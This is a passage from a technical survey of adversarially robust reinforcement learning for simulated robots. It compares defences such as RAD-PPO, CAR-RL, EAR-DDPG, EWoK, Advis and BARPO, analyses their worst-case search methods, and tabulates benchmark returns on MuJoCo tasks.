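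|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | RADIAL-PPO | 3,737 | 2,401 | 3,070 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 3,136 | 1,510 | 2,647 |
| | RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 2,783 | 3,110 |
| Walker2d | RADIAL-PPO | 5,251 | 3,895 | 3,480 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 4,594 | 3,928 | 3,944 |
| | RAD-PPO | 4,743 | 3,922 | 4,136 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,008 | 3,911 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 3,993 | 3,530 | 3,475 |
| | RAD-PPO | 4,426 | 4,240 | 4,022 |

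RAD-PPO has the highest return in five of the six attack columns, but it leads RADIAL-PPO by only 40 points under PGD on Hopper and ties with WocaR-PPO under MaxDiff on Walker2d. Both attacks treat each step separately, as CCER does. The table does not include a learned adversary, the kind of attack that exposed RADIAL-PPO's weakness on Walker2d.

### Averaging over what the true state might be

CCER assumes the worst nearby state at every step, whether or not anyone is attacking. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, use a belief instead, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. The adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is the value the agent would have if its observation were true, minus its value given the belief. Its cumulative form, C-ACoE, adds up one-step differences:

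δ(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γ × average δ(z′, b′)

R(b, a) is the action's average reward under the belief b, and b′ is the belief after the next observation. Suppose the action earns 1 if the observation is true and 0.4 in another possible state. If the belief gives each state a probability of 0.5, R(b, a) is 0.7 and the step adds 0.3. If the belief puts all its weight on the worse state, the step adds 0.6, the same as in CCER.

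The formula contains no minimum over actions or states, but the belief has to come from some model of how the attacker chooses false observations. That model may again require a search for harmful observations. If the belief is wrong, C-ACoE averages over the wrong states.

For a fixed policy and a fixed rule for updating beliefs, C-ACoE also satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, so repeated updates converge. Belaire and colleagues bound the distance between C-ACoE and ACoE by γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest value without an attack, and Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the distribution of next states predicted from the observation and the distribution of next observations predicted from the belief. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can reach 100, and the bound is then 9,900Ξ.

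In a deterministic simulator, if two starting points lead to even slightly different next states, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound exceeds any possible loss. The paper also gives an analysis using Wasserstein distance, which is small when the next states are close together and so suits robots better. Both versions compare C-ACoE with the loss under the attacker described by the belief, not under the strongest attacker.

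The continuous-action algorithm, δ-PPO, subtracts λ times the estimated C-ACoE from PPO's advantage, much as WocaR-PPO adds a multiple of its worst-attack value. PPO needs these estimates only for actions it has taken, so it doesn't have to search over all possible torques. Belaire and colleagues report that the approach significantly outperforms earlier defences on benchmarks including MuJoCo, with PA-AD among the attacks tested.

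### Assuming that the best action stays the same

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) introduces CAR-RL (consistent adversarial robust reinforcement learning), which removes the worst case from the Bellman target by assuming that no allowed false observation changes which action is best. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under attack, so the ordinary Bellman operator, which is a contraction, has the right fixed point.

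The remaining problem is learning that policy accurately enough. Suppose a critic is wrong by 0.1 at 99 nearby observations and by 8 at one other. Its average error is about 0.18, but an adversary can show the agent the one bad observation every time. CAR-RL therefore trains to reduce the largest error instead of the average. For PPO, the error is in the policy's action probabilities, so training doesn't need a list of actions. CAR-RL still searches over false observations, but it does so when computing the loss, not the target.

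The assumption fails in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where the adversary makes each state look like one that requires a different action. With continuous torques, it usually holds only approximately at best, because the best torque tends to change slightly from one state to the next. When the robot is close to falling, a small difference in its angle may require a very different correction, and the ordinary value can then be far above the worst case.

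### Lost guarantees and timid agents

The main objection to softening the worst case is that it gives up the guarantee. If α or κ stays fixed, the critic can overestimate the return under the strongest attack even with unlimited computing time. More gradient steps or restarts can reduce the error of an ordinary search, but they cannot eliminate this overestimate.

For robots, though, most methods that aim at the exact minimum already lack the guarantee because their searches can fail, so the practical question is whether the softened target trains better agents. Belaire and colleagues describe worst-case methods as extremely conservative, but their own results on robots show a modest loss in score. Without an attack, RAD-PPO scored 3% to 11% more than WocaR-PPO, and RADIAL-PPO, which does not use regret, scored more than both.

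Softening does not prevent timidity either. On HalfCheetah, both VALT agents earned a little over half of SAC's return without an attack. The size of this loss depended heavily on the training data. Nakanishi and colleagues tested VALT-SOFT without the penalty on output changes, keeping the operator the same and varying how much of the data was collected under attack. With none, it scored 9,083 normally and 1,290 in the worst case. With half, it scored 7,782 and 2,660, and with all, 6,100 and 3,329.

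Softening is easier to justify early in training, when a harsh adversary can stop the agent from learning anything useful. On Ant, with all data collected under attack and α fixed at 4, three of eight VALT-SOFT runs got stuck in poor behaviour. When α instead fell gradually from 1,000 to 4, all eight learned steadily, and the median agent's worst return was 3,022, compared with 2,908 for the fixed setting. VALT-EPS similarly raises κ to 1 during training, so its target ends up as the ordinary worst case, which it uses two gradient steps to find.

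## Testing corners and random samples

Gradient steps have to run one after another, but a graphics processor can score hundreds of actions at once. Some methods therefore pick a short list of candidates, evaluate them in parallel and keep the worst. Others keep all the candidates and give the bad ones more weight.

### The corners of the action box

In *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, Kim and Shibuya (2026) apply this idea to the noisy action attack, in which the environment blends the agent's action with the adversary's. Their method, EAR-DDPG (efficient action-robust DDPG), does not use AR-DDPG's adversary network. In each state it compares only the corners of the box of torques, which are the adversary actions that set every torque to its lower or upper limit, and picks the one whose blend with the agent's action has the lowest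 value. With d joints there are 2^d corners: 8 for Hopper, 64 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 256 for Ant and 131,072 for Humanoid.

Why should the worst action be at a corner? Kim and Shibuya approximate the critic near the blended action a by

Q(s, a + u) ≈ Q(s, a) + g·u + ½ u·Hu

Here u is a small change in the action, g lists the critic's slopes and H describes its curvature. They argue that if a lies at the edge of the allowed range, the slope term dominates, so the critic is nearly linear and has its minimum at a corner. If a lies inside the range, the slope is zero because the agent has already found the best action, so only the curvature matters. They treat the critic as convex (bowl-shaped) in this case and state that a convex function over a box also has its optimum at a corner.

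That last step is wrong for a minimum. The bowl a² is lowest at 0, in the middle of the range from −1 to 1, while both corners have a value of 1. But if the agent has climbed to a maximum, the critic curves downwards on every side, as −a² does, and a concave function like this does have its minimum at a corner. Along any line segment, a concave function is lowest at one of the two ends. From any action in the box, one can therefore move the first torque to whichever limit gives the lower value, then the second, and so on, reaching a corner without ever raising the value.

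So the conclusion still holds if the agent is near a maximum and the critic is concave across the whole box. Early in training, the agent may be far from a maximum. A slope of zero can also occur at a saddle point. For example, with two torques x and y between −1 and 1, the critic −x² + y² equals 0 at all four corners but −1 at x = 1, y = 0. Where the critic is linear, one backward pass gives the signs of the slopes, which identify the worst corner.

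On the one-joint critic, the agent's torque of 0.2 is close to the peak at 0.102. If the adversary can change this torque by up to ε, checking the two corners gives almost exactly the worst value for every ε up to 0.95. At ε = 0.7, the corner search finds a value of −0.2875, while gradient descent from 0.2 stops at a value of −0.114. But if the adversary can replace the action entirely, the corners are −1 and 1, and the corner search returns −0.2, missing the valley where the value is −0.396. At γ = 0.99, this gap could make the critic's values as much as 19 too high.

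Kim and Shibuya tested EAR-DDPG on Hopper-v4, with the adversary contributing a tenth of each blended action. Training took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 steps. AR-DDPG took 6.54 seconds when it updated the adversary as often as the agent, and 3.67 seconds when it updated the adversary once for every ten agent updates. Checking eight corners therefore takes about as long as training an adversary with the less frequent updates. When they changed the robot's body masses to between 0.1 and 2.1 times normal, EAR-DDPG was about as robust as the slower version of AR-DDPG. This test had no adversary, so it doesn't show which search finds the worse actions.

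Testing all 256 corners is still manageable for Ant. For Humanoid, a batch of 256 transitions requires 34 million critic evaluations per update. Running them all at once would take 34 gigabytes of memory to store the outputs of a single 256-unit layer.

This method is less suited to observation attacks. An adversary may be unable to reach a given corner of the action box with any false observation, as in the example where the reachable torques form a slanted parallelogram. It can use any corner of the box of false observations, but that box has 2,048 corners for Hopper and about 4 × 10³¹ for Ant. The policy network is also nonlinear, so the worst observation may not be at a corner.

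### How many random samples are enough

With random sampling, the designer chooses the number of candidates, however many joints the robot has. One random action misses the worst fraction p of all actions with probability 1 − p. All n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 16 independent random samples falls in the worst tenth of actions is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 samples, and a 95% chance of hitting the worst hundredth takes 299.

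On the one-joint critic, the torques within 0.1 of the worst one make up a tenth of the range, so sixteen random samples have an 81% chance of finding a value within 0.03 of the minimum.

The formula does not include the number of joints, which makes sampling look better than it is. With torques scaled to between −1 and 1, a random sample lands within 0.1 of the worst torque on all d joints with probability at most 0.1^d. A 50% chance of getting at least one such sample takes about 700 samples for Hopper, 69 million for Ant and 7 × 10¹⁶ for Humanoid.

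Random samples still easily hit the worst tenth of actions, but with many joints most of that tenth is far from the worst case. For example, if a critic adds up the torques, its minimum with Ant's eight joints is −8, but the worst tenth includes every action with a value below about −2.1, because high and low torques tend to cancel in a random draw. With 17 joints, the minimum is −17 and the worst tenth begins at about −3.1.

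*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) raises a similar objection to methods that test a finite set of simulated physics models. The worst model may lie between the tested ones, so these methods can miss it.

A sampled minimum can also be too low, because taking the minimum tends to select actions that the critic undervalues. If 16 actions are all truly worth 10 and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate averages 8.2. With 256 actions, it averages 7.2. Sampling more actions therefore reduces the search error but increases this underestimation.

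### Noise samples scored by the critic

Sampling was among the first ways to attack agents with continuous actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a "naive" attack in which the adversary adds each of several random noise vectors to the true observation. The actor network turns each false observation into an action, and the critic scores that action in the true state. The adversary then shows the agent the observation that led to the lowest score. This search needs no bounds on the policy because the actor itself produces every candidate action from a false observation.

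Their gradient-based attack instead computes one gradient of the critic with respect to the observation, samples random step lengths along that direction, and again keeps the observation with the lowest score. For DDPG, the gradient formula includes a term for how the value would change if the true state changed. An observation attack leaves the true state unchanged, so this term can point the search in the wrong direction. Scoring every candidate in the true state limits the effect of this error.

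A third attack, plain gradient descent, takes as many gradient steps as the others take samples, and uses the end point without comparing it with earlier points. Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on CartPole and on Mountain Car, where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill. Sampling step lengths along the gradient direction did the most damage, followed by naive sampling and then plain gradient descent. But the agent observes only four numbers in CartPole and two in Mountain Car, so noise samples cover the box far better than they would for Ant.

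Pattanaik and colleagues then used the gradient-based attack to retrain DDPG agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah. When physical parameters changed, the retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary DDPG agents with the same total training. The comparison did not include attacks on the retrained agents.

### When samples make good starting points

A gradient search can start from the worst of the random samples. The table compares the options when the adversary can replace the action entirely. The results for random samples are medians. A pass is one forward or backward run through the critic.

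| Search | Passes | One-joint critic | Eight torques added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gradient steps from the agent's action | 40 | −0.114 | −8 |
| All corners | 2 or 256 | −0.200 | −8 |
| 16 random samples | 16 | −0.392 | −2.8 |
| 16 samples, then 20 gradient steps from the worst | 56 | −0.396 | −8 |
| True minimum | | −0.396 | −8 |

On the one-joint critic, the combined search finds the true minimum more than 99.9% of the time. Four full gradient searches from random points are less reliable and take 160 passes.

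Starting from random points works when the deepest valley is wide, as it is on the one-joint critic. The share of the box that valley covers can shrink quickly as joints are added. If the critic were the sum of eight copies of the one-joint critic, one per torque, less than 1% of random starts would lead to the true minimum. With 17 copies, about one in 25,000 would.

Random starts also help when the agent's action is at a peak, where the slope is zero and gradient descent does not move. SA-PPO's search for the observation that changes the policy most has the same problem, because the change is smallest at the true observation and the slope there is also zero. SA-PPO adds noise to move the search off that point. Andam and colleagues report that a bug in the original code, which later codebases inherited, made the noise too weak early in training.

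There is some evidence that real critics have several peaks and valleys. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) describes a test problem with two-dimensional actions and one step per episode, in which DDPG quickly settled on a local maximum. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, observed the same difficulty in robot hand control and restricted locomotion. Their agent uses the critic to pick the best action proposed by several actors, and learns simplified versions of the critic that are easier to optimize. It found the best action more often than other designs did. An adversary could also generate several proposals and pick the one the critic rates lowest.

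### Resampling the next state

Sampling can also imitate an adversary that changes the environment's transition probabilities. EWoK, from Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, simulates the agent's action N times from the same state. It then chooses one of the resulting next states, with probability proportional to

exp(−V(s′)/κ)

and continues the episode from there. If three next states are worth 10, 8 and 2 and κ = 4, their probabilities are 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent trains on these pessimistic episodes with any ordinary algorithm.

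The formula comes from a theorem about adversaries whose transition probabilities have a limited KL divergence from the normal ones. The strongest such adversary multiplies each normal probability by an exponential factor of this kind. If each round recomputes the values exactly and then updates the transitions, the distance to the true worst-case value shrinks by a factor of γ per round. The practical algorithm instead uses a learned value network, N samples and the same κ everywhere.

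Kim and Sreenath point out that putting all the probability on the worst of m equally likely samples produces a KL divergence of log m. For three samples this is 1.10, whereas the 10–16–74 split gives only 0.35. Always taking the worst sample therefore makes the adversary stronger as the number of samples grows, and can exceed its budget. This objection does not apply to an adversary that may choose any action in a box, since more samples then only bring the search closer to the correct answer.

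MuJoCo is deterministic, so simulating the same action ten times gives the same next state every time. Wang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the actions in three Walker tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. With N = 10, their adversary in effect chooses among ten random pushes to six torques, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is among the worst tenth of possible pushes. Agents trained against this adversary lost less reward than ordinary SAC and TD3 agents when the average push moved away from zero, and they generally also lost less when joint damping changed. On the running task, they got less reward than the ordinary agents under normal conditions. A small N limited the benefit, but raising N did not always help.

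Training took about six hours instead of five with SAC. The larger drawback is that EWoK has to return the simulator to the same state for every sample, which is impossible on a physical robot.

The algorithm in Jiao and Li (2025), *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, needs only the next state that the agent observes. The adversary may move a total probability of σ from some next states to others, and it does the most harm by moving it from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state. If the observed state's value is above a threshold, the algorithm uses the lowest-value state in the update instead. With equally likely next states worth 10, 8 and 2, a lowest-value state worth 0 and σ = 0.2, it replaces the best state 60% of the times it is observed, and the average falls from 6.67 to 4.67.

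The algorithm estimates the threshold from earlier observations, and Jiao and Li prove that it needs no more samples than ordinary Q-learning, up to logarithmic factors. But it stores values in a table and scans every state for the lowest value. On a robot, that scan would be another search over a continuous space, and it might find a state the robot could not reach in a single step.

### Adversarial importance sampling

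In September 2026, Andam and colleagues introduced Advis (adversarial importance sampling). The agent plays ordinary episodes without an attacker, so Advis samples no adversarial actions. It reweights each episode's return according to how much more or less likely that episode would have been under attack.

To compute the weights, Advis takes the worst-case probability densities that RADIAL-PPO computes from bounds on the policy and divides each by the density under the policy that collected the data. In the earlier RADIAL-PPO example, a good action gets a ratio of 0.69 and a bad one 1.13. The episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so it can account for harm that builds up over time, which RADIAL-PPO's one-step loss doesn't capture.

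Multiplying the ratios also makes the estimate unstable. After 100 good steps at 0.69, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a few episodes with many bad steps can dominate the average. Andam and colleagues reduce the variance in several ways. They raise the attack budget gradually, compute the weights over short windows of an episode, and use one of three alternative estimators:

- PDIS (per-decision importance sampling) multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step.
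- WIS (weighted importance sampling) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes.
- WPDIS combines the two.

For two episodes with returns of 1,000 and 200 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary estimate is (100 + 180)/2 = 140, lower than either return. WIS gives 280. WIS always stays between the lowest and highest observed returns, but it is biased in small samples. With a single episode, for example, it gives that episode's unweighted return. In tests, WIS and WPDIS generally performed better than PDIS, particularly against the strongest attackers, and WPDIS varied least.

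Andam and colleagues describe PDIS as unbiased, but that requires the worst-case densities to form a proper probability distribution. Here each density depends on how the action turned out, whereas a real adversary has to falsify the observation before the agent draws its action. In the same example, if the half of all torques closest to the policy's mean are good and the rest are bad, the densities add up to 1.35 instead of 1, so the average weight grows by 35% per step. WIS and WPDIS divide by the sum of the weights, which corrects the scale and may partly explain why they did better.

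Like RADIAL-PPO, Advis estimates the value of actions from returns in undisturbed episodes, so its estimate can be wrong for an action that is harmful only if the attack continues. Also, no set of weights can account for an outcome, such as a fall, that never occurs in those episodes. EWoK avoids the second problem by steering the agent into bad states during training, which requires extra simulation.

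Advis needs neither extra simulation nor another network. With a batch size close to that of the other methods, it took 1.4 times as long as PPO to train on HalfCheetah, while SA-PPO took 1.9 times as long and RADIAL-PPO 2.0. Most of the work added for robustness was computing the bounds, which took 22% of training time, while the reweighted loss took 4%. Although the loss is a flawed estimate, it produced agents with the highest worst-case returns of the six methods that Andam and colleagues compared.

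## What the continuous-control benchmarks show across methods

Advis performed best in a much larger test than most robust agents face. In two papers from September 2026, Andam and colleagues attacked eleven kinds of robust PPO agent with the same large set of adversaries. The papers share some results, so they count as one body of evidence. Neither shows how an undefended agent performs under these attacks, but a December 2025 study by a different group does, and it also includes the Ant task.

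### One protocol for eleven defences

Both papers test observation attacks on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d at the usual budgets. Every agent trained for 2 million steps and had the same small policy network, with two layers of 64 units and no memory. In ATLA and PA-ATLA, the adversary collected another 2 million steps.

For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues tried a grid of settings, such as learning rates and the weight of the robustness loss, with three training seeds. They discarded agents that did poorly without an attack, then agents that failed against a small sample of attackers. The remaining agents were tested against the full set, and the papers report the one that did best. Because the same attackers were used to choose the best agent and to score it, the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

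The full set contains 2,328 attackers per agent, of which 1,296 use PA-AD, 600 use SA-RL and 432 use RS. They cover 776 combinations of settings, with three seeds each. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes, and its score is the average of the middle half of the returns. Attacking one agent on one robot took 1,382 CPU-hours, two thirds of it for PA-AD. For six methods, the total is about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or nearly a year on a single processor. This excludes the agents' training and the attacks used to select them.

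The table gives the lowest return under each type of attack for the six methods in the Advis paper.

| Task | Training | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| | ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
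| | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| | ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | 1,569 | 1,642 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| | ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
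| | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Advis has the highest worst-case return on each robot, but on HalfCheetah it leads RADIAL-PPO by only 83 points, and both have standard deviations above 500. On Hopper, Advis has the lowest return of the six methods when there is no attack.

A few attackers can decide how methods rank by worst-case return. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lowest return is 401, while Advis's is 2,155. But when Andam and colleagues averaged returns over a larger share of the strongest attackers, above 2% and up to 10%, SA-PPO did better than Advis. SA-PPO's low score therefore comes from a few dozen of the 2,328 attackers. If 1% of attackers are that strong, a test with 30 random attackers will include none of the strong ones 74% of the time.

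The Advis paper also repeats part of the comparison using A3C, another algorithm that trains a policy by gradient steps. Under RS attacks, Advis again beat SA-PPO's penalty and RADIAL's loss on all three robots, but on Hopper it led by 4 points out of 996. The comparison includes none of the surrogate operators. Andam and colleagues tried the method based on adversarial counterfactual error, but left it out because it did not converge within 2 million steps.

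### Which earlier rankings survive

In the second September paper, Andam and colleagues test five more agents against the same attackers. Two of the agents are RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty on output changes added. The other three use a new method, RaC (robustness as a constraint), which adjusts the weight of the robustness loss during training.

RaC-SA and RaC-Radial set a tolerance for the drop in return under attack, such as 20%. The weight rises while the estimated drop exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. RaC-SA estimates the drop from SA-PPO's penalty, and RaC-Radial combines that penalty with RADIAL's loss. RaC-Mono has no tolerance and instead uses WocaR's worst-attack critic, requiring that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

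Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-PPO with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RADIAL-PPO with penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
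| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

In 2022, WocaR-PPO had the highest worst-case return on every robot. It has the lowest in the Advis paper, but the WocaR-PPO agents tested there lacked the penalty that the original version used. With the penalty, WocaR-PPO beats plain RADIAL-PPO and SA-PPO on all three robots. The penalty also helps RADIAL-PPO, and when both methods use it they perform about equally well, so WocaR-PPO no longer has a clear lead over RADIAL-PPO.

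The worst-attack critic may still help when combined with the penalty. SA-PPO uses only the penalty, and its worst return on Walker2d is about 4,000 points below that of WocaR-PPO with the penalty. On Hopper, the difference is only 22 points.

PA-ATLA still outperforms ATLA on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but not on Hopper. Both methods rank lower on most robots than they did in earlier results, but the original agents had memory and the penalty, and trained for at least 5 million steps. Liang and colleagues had already found that PA-ATLA performs worse when training is short. The new results compare the core ideas fairly with limited data, but they don't show that the full versions are weak.

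Advis also loses its lead on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where both older methods do better once they have the penalty, as does RaC-SA. It stays first only on Hopper. The penalty might improve Advis as well.

RaC-SA improves on SA-PPO's worst return by about 1,000 points on HalfCheetah and 3,500 on Walker2d, but scores 55 points lower on Hopper. It sets the weight automatically, but its tolerance still needs tuning. The reported agents use a tolerance of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. Raising the tolerance to 50% on Walker2d lowers the return under RS from 4,858 to 1,679.

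The estimated loss also contains the very large constant from the SA-MDP bound. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a return of 100, a tolerance of 20% requires the average distance between the normal and attacked action distributions to stay below 0.001. If training rarely brings the distance that low, the weight rises to its upper limit, which Andam and colleagues also tuned.

### How a strong adversary can trap training

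Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* why robust training often lowers ordinary returns. Robustness need not lower these returns under CAR-RL's assumption that no allowed false observation changes which action is best. But training improves a policy in small steps, and it can stop at a poor policy that no small step improves.

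One example has two states and two actions, and the adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other. A policy that always takes the first action has an average value of 1.03, while one that always takes the second has −0.65. Ordinary training can get from the worse policy to the better one by first switching to the first action in the second state, which raises the value to 0.22, and then making the same switch in the first state.

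The halfway policy acts differently in the two states, so an adversary can swap them and cut its value to −2.09. Swapping doesn't affect a policy with the same action probabilities in both states. But as that policy's probability of taking the first action rises from 0, its value drops to about −0.94 before it starts to climb. Every small step away from the bad policy therefore lowers the worst-case value, and training against the strongest adversary gets stuck at −0.65 from about a third of starting policies.

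The same pattern appears on simulated robots. Without an attack, ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation), which trains PPO against the strongest adversary, earned 32% to 72% less reward than PPO, but it did far better than PPO under attack.

### BARPO

Li and colleagues propose BARPO (bilevel ARPO), which trains the agent against a milder adversary. Like the MaxDiff attack, this adversary looks for the false observation that changes the policy's actions most, and it does so with a noisy gradient search. The search therefore doesn't look for the worst-case action, and it needs no critic. The agent then learns to earn a high return when it acts on the false observation. SA-PPO runs the same kind of search but uses the result only in a penalty.

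To justify this, they prove that when an adversary lowers the agent's value by gradient steps, the minimum loss grows with the change in the action distribution, provided the change is small. The proof doesn't rule out another observation that changes the distribution less and does more damage.

The full version of BARPO also mixes in PPO's ordinary objective. The table lists the return without an attack, then the lowest return across six attacks: random noise, MaxDiff, RS, SA-RL, PA-AD and a search guided by an ordinary critic. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and report median performance.

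| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
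| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO has the highest worst-case return on every robot. Its lead over the next-best method is large on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but only 54 points on Hopper. When there is no attack, it earns at least 93% of PPO's return.

Li and colleagues also recovered ordinary returns without the milder adversary, by mixing PPO's ordinary objective into ARPO. This raised ARPO's return without an attack from 1,412 to 4,997 on HalfCheetah and recovered most or all of the loss on the other robots. The choice of adversary mattered more under attack. With the ordinary objective in both methods, BARPO's worst return under attack was 8% higher than ARPO's on Walker2d, 19% higher on Hopper, 2.4 times as high on Ant and nearly three times as high on HalfCheetah.

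Andam and colleagues measured SA-PPO's training time at 1.9 times PPO's. BARPO's search resembles SA-PPO's, so its training time is probably similar.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with any attack of fixed strength. An agent can recover from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack makes it impossible to cross a narrow bridge, so the agent never learns to cross. An attack weak enough to let the agent cross would be too weak to be useful elsewhere.

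The method adjusts the attack strength in each state so that the agent can still achieve at least the worst-case value plus a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal values. If an action is worth 10 normally and 2 under the strongest attack, α = 0.3 leaves at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 achievable. With intermediate values of α, this training did better than training at a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength, and it preserved performance when there was no attack.

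### Why published scores disagree

The same defence can get very different scores on the same robot with the same attack budget. The table shows the worst returns on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15. The earlier figure for SA-PPO comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two come from Liang and colleagues.

| Training | 2021–22 papers | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,028 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
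| RADIAL-PPO | 2,674 | 1,327 | 4,028 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,269 | 2,270 | −89, or 4,397 with the penalty |

Some of the variation comes from differences between the agents. Li and colleagues used the original code for these defences, including WocaR-PPO's, which computes its box with a fixed perturbation of 0.01. Andam and colleagues wrote their own implementations without memory and ran them in a newer version of the simulator.

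Researchers also differ in which agent they report. Li and colleagues report the median of 17 training runs, while Pinto and colleagues' highest RARL scores came from the best of 50. If worst-case returns across runs were normally distributed with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the median of 17 runs would be about 2,000, but the best of those 17 would average about 3,800.

Attackers with the same name can also differ in strength. Andam and colleagues report that the original PA-AD paper attacked robots with a loss it recommended for discrete actions, so they used a different loss. Many papers omit the strongest attacks.

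Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prune a network by setting some of its weights to zero and report robust returns 1.1 to 1.6 times those of an unpruned SA-PPO network. Their results can't be compared with the tables above, because they report returns only relative to that network and their four attacks do not include SA-RL or PA-AD. The title also overstates the theorem, which proves only that pruning cannot raise a particular upper bound on the loss. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed once more than half the weights were removed.

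Small differences in the budget matter too. On Walker2d, Advis's worst return under RS falls from 3,190 at ε = 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. On Hopper, Advis leads SA-PPO by 250 points at ε = 0.075 but by only 37 at 0.1.

Budgets for action and observation attacks use different units. An action attack with ε = 0.2 can move each torque by a tenth of its full range. An observation attack with ε = 0.15 changes normalised sensor readings, and the resulting change in torque depends on the policy. OA-TD3's scores under action attacks therefore cannot show whether it is more robust than WocaR-PPO.

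A defence also has an advantage when the test resembles its training, as it did for OA-TD3 under Min-OA-Q and for ATLA under SA-RL.

### Does the number of joints matter?

Searching for the worst action should get harder as the number of torques grows, so the benefit of robust training might shrink on more complex robots. The table shows how much each method raised the worst-case return over ordinary training in the same study. A dash means the experiments compared here don't include a worst-case return.

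| Approach | Training | Hopper, 3 torques | Walker2d, 6 | HalfCheetah, 6 | Ant, 8 | Humanoid, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, action attack | OA-PPO | 1,102 | 617 | – | 637 | – |
| | OA-TD3 | 293 | 432 | 287 | 2,134 | – |
| Learned adversary | PA-ATLA | 1,369 | 1,444 | 4,500 | 5,566 | – |
| Bounds | RADIAL-PPO | 914 | 90 | 1,540 | 5,471 | – |
| | WocaR-PPO | 1,092 | 728 | 2,483 | 4,937 | – |
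| Surrogate operator | VALT-SOFT | 7 | 4,644 | 3,635 | 4,710 | – |
| Largest change of action | SA-PPO | 1,207 | 661 | 1,656 | 5,462 | tested in 2020 |
| | BARPO | 1,261 | 2,363 | 3,394 | 5,932 | – |
| Testing corners | EAR-DDPG | no attacker | – | – | – | – |
| Reweighted samples | Advis | no baseline | no baseline | no baseline | – | – |

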